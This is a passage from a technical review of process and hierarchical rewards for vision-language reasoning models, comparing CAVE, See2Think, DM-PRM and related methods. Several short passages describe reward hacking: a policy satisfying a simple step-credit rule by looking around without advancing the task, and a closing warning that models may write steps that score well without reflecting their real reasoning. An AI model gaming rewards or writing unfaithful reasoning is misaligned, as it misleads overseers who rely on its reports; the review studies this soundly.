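The evidence statements come from the scripts that generate the training puzzles, and the team checked them by hand. The team avoided AI-written evidence because current models are weak at these tasks, which include tracing one curve among many and matching a rotated fragment to a satellite picture. These labels are more trustworthy than a judge model's, but each kind of question needs its own generator.

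The team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 5,000 of these questions and tested it on three benchmarks, including its own TRACER-Bench. The table weights the published results by number of questions (2,718 in total).

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learning to use the zoom tool only | 26.5 |
| Reward for the right answer only | 27.8 |
| Belief credit only | 29.6 |
| CAVE without belief credit | 30.9 |
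| CAVE without evidence credit | 31.3 |
| CAVE without focus credit | 31.6 |
| Full CAVE | 33.3 |

Full CAVE beat the answer-only reward by 5.6 points, and removing any one credit lowered the score by 1.7 to 2.4 points. Some of the gain comes from training on the kinds of puzzles in TRACER-Bench, but CAVE still reached 30.7% when the team trained it on more general questions with evidence statements added. The tasks remain very hard for a model of this size. Random guessing scores 24.1%, GPT-5.2 scores 61.8% and people score 98.3%.

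Guo and colleagues also report that the share of useful zooms rose from 21.4% to 55.4%. They define a useful zoom as one with a positive belief or evidence gain, and the reward trains for these gains, so the rise does not independently confirm that the zooms are better.

### Giving the credit to the zoom itself

*Learning Where to Look* assigns credit more precisely. When the model's choice of where to zoom is uncertain, the method samples several alternative zooms from the same preceding text. A judge model receives the question, the reference answer and each zoomed region, and labels the evidence in the region insufficient (−1), partial (0) or sufficient (+1). The method normalises these labels within the set of alternatives and applies the result only to the tokens that specify the region, so later reasoning errors don't affect the credit for choosing it.

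Accuracy on three high-resolution image benchmarks rose by 4.1 to 4.7 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and by 10.0 to 15.8 points for the 2-billion-parameter version. However, the judge rates each region separately, which suits questions whose evidence is all in one place. In the chart question, a close view of one bar could count only as partial evidence, even if the model had already read the other bar.

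BRAID and this method both depend on a judge that can assess image operations. In *What, Whether and How?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested older models on 1,206 reasoning chains that include such operations, with each step labelled by people. The best open model, Ovis2-34B, classified 41.7% of the steps correctly, compared with 83.6% for people. The models tended to approve incorrect steps and often caught fewer than 5% of the errors in tool use or spatial relations.

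### See2Think: whether models use the pictures

Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *See2Think*, built a benchmark of 1,200 problems in 12 categories, from geometry to robot manipulation. They removed any problem that a model could solve from a caption in at least three of five attempts. Four models then worked on every problem in four settings:

- They reasoned in text about the original image.
- They planned visual actions, such as highlighting an object, that nobody carried out.
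- They planned actions, and a separate image editor carried them out and returned the result.
- The editor returned a natural-looking picture with the relevant content deliberately altered.

| Model | Text only | Planned actions | Returned pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 48.0 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| o3 | 43.5 | 40.8 | 43.8 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0 | 58.2 | 56.2 | 53.9 |
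| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7 | 37.2 | 35.7 | 34.8 |

Returned pictures gave the best result only for o3, where they beat text by 0.3 points. Altering the pictures lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on average. Almost all of this drop came from the 3D scenes, where accuracy fell by an average of 13.6 points. The models therefore relied on the pictures in 3D scenes, even though correct pictures helped little or not at all there compared with planning alone.

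The drop may understate this reliance because the editor often failed to alter the picture as intended. In a check of 120 altered pictures, only 68 at least partly met all five quality criteria. On those 68 problems, accuracy fell by 8.8 points (six problems).

GPT-5.4 also scored one key step in each chain at 0, 0.5 or 1 on three dimensions. *Action relevance* (whether the action targets useful evidence) averaged between 0.96 and 0.99 for the four models. *Render faithfulness* (whether the picture matches the model's request) averaged only 0.59 to 0.63. *Feedback uptake* (whether later reasoning uses the picture) ranged from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, had the lowest uptake, and the least accurate, Qwen3-VL-32B, had the highest.

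Two people reviewed GPT-5.4's judgements on 240 chains. They considered 75% of the relevance scores, 70% of the faithfulness scores and 80% of the uptake scores fully reasonable, and at least 93% of each at least partly reasonable. The "fully reasonable" figures depend heavily on the reviewer, with one fully accepting 84% of the faithfulness scores and the other only 57%. Both reviewed GPT-5.4's scores and explanations rather than scoring the chains themselves, which may have made them more lenient.

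### Accurate images that don't help, and flawed ones that do

Yan and colleagues compared each chain containing a returned picture with the same model's attempt at the problem using planned actions alone. Combining their three groups of tasks gives these results:

| Faithfulness of the picture | Chains | Wrong answer became right | Right answer became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 285 | 8% | 14% |
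| 0.5 | 3,140 | 10% | 11% |
| 1 | 1,375 | 9% | 9% |

Among chains with fully faithful pictures, as many got worse as improved, and some chains with an unfaithful picture also improved. Variation between two attempts probably explains many of these changes, but the pattern suggests that faithfulness mainly prevents harm. Rewarding faithful pictures could therefore improve the pictures without improving accuracy.

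Picture quality better predicts whether the final answer is right when the task needs the picture. In *Reasoning with Image Generation*, Singhi, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) let models request new pictures, such as a floor plan combining two views of a room. They checked 120 pictures by hand and found 75% faithful. The final answer was right in 87% of cases with a faithful picture and 43% of cases with an unfaithful one. Harder problems may produce both bad pictures and bad answers, but replacing every generated picture with the original image also lowered accuracy on all six tasks. Some accurate pictures still failed to help, including one that correctly showed the missing piece of an object before the model chose a different piece.

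Measuring how much an intermediate image contributes requires changing the image and observing the effect. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) alters either the text or the images in a chain while holding the other fixed. *VBVR-Pro* (2026) found that removing or corrupting an intermediate image harmed its model more than removing or contradicting the intermediate text.

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, apply this idea to single zooms. They replace the region the model selected with a random region of the same shape and keep everything before it unchanged. They measure the zoom's contribution by how much this changes the model's preference for the right answer over the strongest wrong one. On V\*, the contribution was close to zero for 81% of zooms by DeepEyes, a model trained with reinforcement learning to zoom, and for 56% of zooms by Qwen3-VL-8B.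 Qwen3-VL-8B was often nearly certain of the answer before it zoomed, so even an accurate view could add little.

This comparison exposes a weakness in before-and-after measures such as CAVE's belief credit. In DeepEyes, a real zoom raised the preference for the right answer by 0.41 on average, but a random region raised it by 0.36. Most of the rise came from making the request, regardless of what the image showed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the random region added almost nothing, so the size of the problem depends on the model.

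Wang and colleagues suggest using their measure to assign credit during training, which would discourage zooms that make no difference. But an image's contribution also depends on how well the current policy can read it. If a model draws a level line to 40 on the chart and still reads 45, the measured contribution could be zero or negative. Penalising the drawing would then discourage a useful operation before the model had learned to read the result.

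## What the proposals share, where they differ and what they leave undecided

All the proposals start from the same complaint, that a reward for the final answer ignores the quality of the steps. They differ in almost everything else, as the main cases show:

| Case | Unit scored | What earns credit | Source of labels | How the levels combine | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | Steps, plus pairs in training | A correct step that makes progress | People, or continuations | Pairs only add training examples | Selection |
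| VisualPRM | Steps | The right answer is still reachable | 16 continuations per step | Average | Selection |
| VL-PRM300K | Steps or whole solutions | No error so far | Judge model | Average, or one score for the whole | Selection |
| EVPV | Steps and claims about the image | Sound steps with supported claims | Continuations for steps, a larger model for facts | Step score times a reliability factor | Selection |
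| Perceval | False phrases and the answer | A right answer without misreadings | A stronger model | Penalty on the false words | Training and correction |
| SVIP | Steps, on three criteria | Working code, valid logic, confirmed attributes | Program runs and other models | Number of criteria met | Both |
| MMS-PRM | Steps, on criteria chosen for each | A high lowest score | Judge model | Mainly the lowest criterion, then the answer | Training |
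| PS-GRPO | Whole answers | A right answer without a sharp fall in step scores | Continuations and inserted errors | Half the reward after a sharp fall | Training |
| ProcessThinker | Steps | A high chance of reaching the right answer | 4 continuations per step | Average | Training |
| MoCA | Descriptions and reasoning | A right answer and a sufficient description | A text-only model's answers | Weighted sum, then shifted blame | Training |
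| PDCR | Perception steps and reasoning steps | More confidence in the right answer | The policy's own probabilities | Separate scales, then a weighted sum | Training |
| StructReward | Results of steps | A match with the reference solution | Steps from VisualPRM400K | Share of matches, if the answer is right | Training |
| CAVE | Zooms | Progress, new evidence and a suitable size | Puzzle scripts and the policy's probabilities | Weighted sum | Training |

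Perceval, MoCA and PDCR assign different credit to different parts of the same answer. PS-GRPO, ProcessThinker, StructReward and CAVE use their finer scores to compute a single reward for the whole answer.

### One chain under several rules

In the chart question, step 1 misreads the first bar, step 2 reads the second correctly, step 3 subtracts, and step 4 corrects the misreading. Four of the rules label this chain as follows:

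| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any continuation succeeds | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| At least half the continuations succeed | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
| Change in the continuation estimate | Harmful | No effect | Harmful | Helpful |
| A judge model stops at the first error | Wrong | No label | No label | No label |

Raising the threshold to one half catches the misreading, but it also rejects the accurate reading in step 2, because the policy is still unlikely to recover at that point. Stopping at the first error avoids wrongly rejecting step 2 by discarding steps 2 to 4, including the correction.

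The HRM's rule gives each pair of consecutive steps the label of its second step. Suppose steps 1 and 3 are wrong but the final answer is right. The pairs 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4 are then labeled correct, wrong and correct. MoCA shifts no blame in this case, because the final answer is right.

### Whether sound arithmetic on a false reading is an error

Step 3 gets different labels under most of these rules. Its subtraction is valid, but no bar has a value of 45. If an annotator accepts the step, the pair 2–3 is labeled correct too, and the HRM's training data contain no negative pair from this solution.

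The human labels in VisualProcessBench suggest that the wording matters. The annotators accepted 54 + 32 = 86 although the solution should have used other numbers. But when a solution misread an angle on a protractor as 40° and then concluded that the angle measures 40°, they marked both steps as incorrect. They did the same when a solution misread where a curve crosses the axis and then compared those values with the roots of another function.

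These labels are consistent if the annotators judged each statement as written. The sum 54 + 32 = 86 is true regardless of the question, but the other two steps repeat a false claim about the image. By that standard, "55 − 45 = 10" would be correct and "so sales rose by 10" would be wrong, although both express the same reasoning.

The human labels also contain mistakes. One published solution finds the range of some house sales by subtracting the lowest number from the highest. The annotators marked that definition of range as incorrect, along with every later step, although the solution appears to be correct.

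### Truth, usefulness and responsibility

The right label for step 3 depends on what the credit is meant to measure. A designer could reward a step for being true, for helping to reach the answer, or for being responsible for the outcome. The chart solution shows that these targets differ.

Step 2 is true but not useful by the continuation estimate, which stays at 0.25. It still contributes to the right answer, because step 4 uses its value of 55. Step 1 is false and harmful, but it doesn't contribute to the final 15, because step 4 undoes it. The subtraction in step 3 is correct arithmetic, but it lowers the chance of success and contributes nothing to the answer.

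Judge models mostly assess truth, while continuations measure usefulness, which helps explain the 20% agreement between the two kinds of label in VL-PRM300K.

Responsibility is the hardest of the three to measure, because it requires knowing what would have happened without the step. Outcome rewards often assign it incorrectly. Suppose a model reads both bars correctly and then calculates 55 − 40 = 5. GRPO might give every word in the solution an advantage of −1, including the two accurate readings. A method that gives words related to the image 1.5 times the usual weight would change the readings' advantage to −1.5, so they would receive the largest penalty even though the error was in the arithmetic.

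In *From Visual Affinity to Learning Credit in Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) identify this problem and propose a correction that needs no step labels. Their method compares each word's internal features with those typical of above-average and below-average answers. In a below-average answer, words that resemble those in above-average answers receive a smaller share of the penalty. A word's relation to the image affects its weight only if that relation differs between the two groups of answers.

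This method raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by 1.9 to 2.4 points over GSPO, a relative of GRPO, for three models. On the two models where the comparison was made, a similar method without the visual feature provided slightly more than half of the gain. The method also compares words statistically, so a word can resemble those in successful answers without having caused any success.

Some steps prove useful only later, so *GPRM* (2026) gives its scorer the whole solution, including the steps that follow the one it scores. A search could not use such a scorer to choose its next step, because the later steps would not exist yet.

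### Where one step ends and the next begins

How a solution is divided into steps can change its score even if the text and the judgements stay the same. If a scorer gives 1 to each true step and 0 to each false one, the chart solution scores 0, 1, 1 and 1, an average of 0.75. If one step contained both readings and the conclusion that sales rose by 10, the scores would be 0 and 1, averaging 0.5. If step 4 were split into the rereading and the answer, the average would rise to 0.8. The lowest score is 0 in all three cases, which is an argument for using the minimum when the boundaries are arbitrary.

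The proposals seldom keep step boundaries constant. Wang and colleagues used different boundaries in their two experiments with the HRM. VisualPRM's training solutions have 5.6 steps on average, after steps in long solutions were merged, while those in VisualProcessBench have 9.4. Wang and colleagues did not test how much of VisualPRM's error comes from this difference.

*Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning via Reward-Guided Dual-Phase Search* (2025), which deals with text, divides each step into a plan and its execution and scores them separately. In step 1 of the chart question, "read the first bar" is a good plan and "45" is a bad execution. Separate scores could reflect that difference, but the method labels each part correct if any continuation succeeds, so both would probably count as correct here.

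Perceval largely avoids the question by marking false phrases instead of steps. That works for claims about an image, which a scorer can check one at a time, but not for a gap in an argument, where there is no false phrase to mark.

### Whether a few decisive steps should get most of the credit

Averaging treats every step as equally important. Deng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-Online Curriculum RL for Multimodal Reasoning*, argue that only a few steps decide whether a solution succeeds, and that training should concentrate on those. Their method takes written solutions and has the policy complete each one 16 times from every step. If pᵢ is the continuation estimate after step i, the importance of the step is

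Kᵢ = pᵢ ln(pᵢ / pᵢ₋₁) + (1 − pᵢ) ln[(1 − pᵢ) / (1 − pᵢ₋₁)].

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The method keeps the one-third of steps where the divergence is highest, or one step if the solution is short. The method then trains the policy to continue from just before each of these steps, with rewards for the format, the right answer and correct intermediate results. It selects the steps again after each round, since a step that was hard at first may no longer be hard.

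In the chart solution, the four steps score 0.55, 0, 0.05 and about 2. The method would keep only step 4, which seems sensible, but the formula ignores whether a step raises or lowers the estimate. The misreading scores 0.55 because it lowers the estimate from 0.75 to 0.25, whereas a correct first reading that raised the estimate from 0.75 to 1 would score at most 0.29. If the solution had two more steps that had no effect, the method would keep two steps, including the misreading. The reward could then encourage the policy to read the bar as 45. Written reference solutions should contain fewer such errors than the policy's own answers, but the formula does nothing to exclude them.

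Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 187,000 written solutions, then applied the method to it. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average on seven benchmarks from 59.0 to 61.8. Removing the reward for correct intermediate steps lowered the average on five benchmarks by 1.2 points.

That last comparison is hard to interpret because the version without the step reward has exactly the same five scores as a version described as ordinary GRPO without any selection of decisive steps. Two other versions, one that never updates its choice of steps and one that keeps only one step per solution, also have identical scores on all four benchmarks they share. At least one description in each pair may be wrong, or Deng and colleagues may have used one training run for two purposes.

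The number of steps kept made little difference. The average score on four benchmarks was 62.4 with one step and 63.1 to 63.2 with two, three or a third of the steps. The comparison did not include a version that rewarded every step, so it does not show that rewarding only the decisive steps is better than rewarding all steps equally.

Human reviewers also checked the selected steps for 500 questions. Deleting a selected step made the reasoning invalid 65.7 percentage points more often than deleting a random one. This is some evidence that the formula finds steps the argument depends on, which is close to responsibility. The reviewers also considered 81% of the changes between rounds sensible, but they could see which steps the method had chosen, which may have influenced them.

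### How much weight each level should have

The weights in these methods mostly come from trial and error. MMS-PRM gives the answer half the weight when it ranks solutions. Chen, Lou and colleagues gave the steps only 20% in their study of chain-of-step reasoning. Deng and colleagues report that doubling individual weights changed benchmark scores by at most 0.6 points, and take this as a sign that their method is robust.

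Another possible explanation is that GRPO rescales reward differences within each group, so the weights on the parts of the reward matter only when more than one part varies within the group.

BRAID and PDCR add their finer scores after normalising the answer reward. This gives the designer more direct control over the balance between the two, but it also makes a poorly chosen weight more harmful.

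Adjusting the weights does not settle which failures should be able to cancel each other out, the problem Lv and colleagues tried to solve with their worst-criterion rule. It also leaves an incentive to write more steps when the reward is a sum.

### Whether a general model can replace a trained scorer

Training a scorer for reasoning over images has usually required hundreds of thousands of labelled solutions. A general model that could judge steps without further training would make that labelling unnecessary and could be replaced whenever a better one appeared.

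In an early test, Wang and colleagues had InternVL2.5-8B write eight solutions to each question and compared ways of choosing one. Random choices were right 33.0% of the time, and VisualPRM's choices 41.1%. The InternVL2.5 models did little better than random choice as judges. InternVL2.5-8B reached 33.2% when judging its own solutions, and the much larger InternVL2.5-78B reached 34.2%. Both models gave most solutions similar scores, which left little basis for a choice.

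Ong and colleagues found that results also depend on how the judge is used. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved its own results by judging complete solutions, though less than the team's trained scorers did. Its accuracy fell by 0.7 to 2.8 points on all four benchmarks when it chose each next step instead.

Newer general models do better on VisualProcessBench, where Gemini 2.5 Pro beat VisualPRM but not VRPRM. Comparisons between papers need care because prompts affect the results. GPT-4o-mini scored 57.9 in the tests by Wang and colleagues and 53.6 in those by Chen and colleagues, while VisualPRM's scores in the two papers were almost identical. GPT-4o-mini's 4.3-point difference is larger than many reported improvements, such as the 2.4 points that Qiao and colleagues gained on this benchmark over an ordinary PRM trained on the same data.

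The strongest case for general scorers comes from text. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use a decision model, which answers yes-or-no questions about a situation with probabilities. They did not train it or give it any labelled steps. After each attempt at a task, it receives a written log and estimates for every step whether the step made progress. The credit for a step is

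c = (p − μ) / max(σ, 0.1),

where p is the model's probability and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps in the group. The method, DM-PRM, adds this credit to the usual advantage.

The team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on household tasks in a text game and on a simulated shopping site. These are success rates after 150 rounds of training:

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with step credit |
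|---|---|---|
| Household tasks, familiar rooms | 66.3% | 90.0% |
| Household tasks, new rooms | 63.7% | 92.9% |
| Shopping | 59.1% | 72.2% |

These gains are much larger than those of Perceval and PS-GRPO, which improved on plain GRPO by an average of less than two points on questions with images. One likely reason is that GRPO had very little to learn from at first. In the first round, every attempt failed in 9 of 16 groups of household tasks and 14 of 16 groups of shopping tasks. The decision model could still tell useful steps from useless ones in those groups. Scoring cost less than $20 per household run and took under 2% of the training time.

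The quality of the step scores mattered more than their presence. In a shorter test, the team replaced the decision model with a simple rule that credited any valid action that had an effect and did not repeat an earlier one. Success in familiar rooms was 11% with this rule, compared with 37% for plain GRPO and 72% with the decision model. The policy had learned to look around and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task.

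In the shopping tasks, comparing every step with the overall average taught the policy to keep browsing and buy less, even though the judgements were good. An untrained policy usually buys the wrong product, so purchases scored 0.08 on average, compared with 0.46 for searches and 0.20 for all steps together. Fan and colleagues solved this problem by comparing purchases with purchases and searches with searches. PDCR separates perception from reasoning for a similar reason.

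These experiments don't fully support the paper's title. The decision model reads a text log that states what each action did, whereas a scorer for the chart question would have to work out from the chart where the first bar ends. The log also states whether the attempt succeeded. On the household tasks, the kind of step explained several times more of the variation in scores than the outcome did, so the model was not simply repeating the result. For shopping, the question includes an instruction to use the outcome when judging the steps. If the model also used the outcome to judge steps in the chart question, it might approve the misreading because the final answer was right.

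Adapting the method to a new task also takes some work. After four pilot training runs with the first version of the shopping question, the team used scripted examples with known labels to choose the final question from four versions.

### Whether the extra level causes the gain

A hierarchical reward usually comes with other advantages, such as more training data, more computation or the knowledge of a stronger model. An experiment can isolate the effect of one level only by removing that level and keeping everything else the same. The table lists the comparisons that come closest to this, along with some that are less controlled. Differences are in percentage points of accuracy.

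| Comparison | What else differs | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| VisualPRM or an ORM, choosing from 8 solutions | Step labels took far more computation | 1.5 |
| HRM or PRM on MATH500, 512 candidates | The HRM had about 30% more samples and 43% more training time | 4.8 |
| VL-PRM300K with or without perception errors | Removing them left a third of the data | 0.5 to 3.1 |
| Perceval or plain GRPO, eight benchmarks | Perceval adds a model trained on a stronger model's labels | 1.7 (3B), 1.1 (7B) |
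| PS-GRPO or plain GRPO, six benchmarks | PS-GRPO adds a trained scorer | About 1.8 |
| Chen, Lou and colleagues: PRM scores for steps and answer, or for the answer alone | Very little | 1.8 |
| Yang and Chen: coverage of the reference with fixed weights, or answer only | Coverage needs a judge and written references | −0.3 |

The comparison by Chen, Lou and colleagues is the most informative. The same PRM supplied the reward in both versions, so access to another model cannot explain the gain. However, the PRM had learned to score steps and may have been less suited to scoring an answer alone.

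Setting Perceval's penalty to zero turns the method into plain GRPO with the same questions and starting policy, which allows a clean comparison of training. However, *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* lists two ChartQA scores for the smaller policy at the recommended penalty, 86.5 and 85.0. The gain on that benchmark is 3.2 points with the first score and 1.7 with the second.

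Labeling VisualPRM's training data took 16 continuations for each of 2 million steps. The same computation could have produced millions of extra solutions with outcome labels, so VisualPRM's lead over the ORM does not show that step labels are the best use of a fixed amount of computation.

A stricter test would use the same judge, with the same number of calls, in two versions of training. The judge would score every step in one version and score the whole answer repeatedly in the other, with those repeated scores averaged for training. If scoring every step still worked better, the advantage would have to come from knowing where the errors are. None of the comparisons in the table is set up this way.

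### From experiments to released models

These experiments generally add step rewards to models that other developers had already released, such as Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL2.5. They therefore do not show whether step rewards help in the much larger training runs that produce such models, or how widely developers use them there. A gain of one or two points on an 8-billion-parameter model may not justify scoring every step in those runs, particularly if the scorer has to be at least as good at reading images as the model it trains.

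A model rewarded for its written reasoning may learn to write steps that score well, whether or not they reflect how it reached the answer. That would make the reasoning weaker evidence of what the model did.
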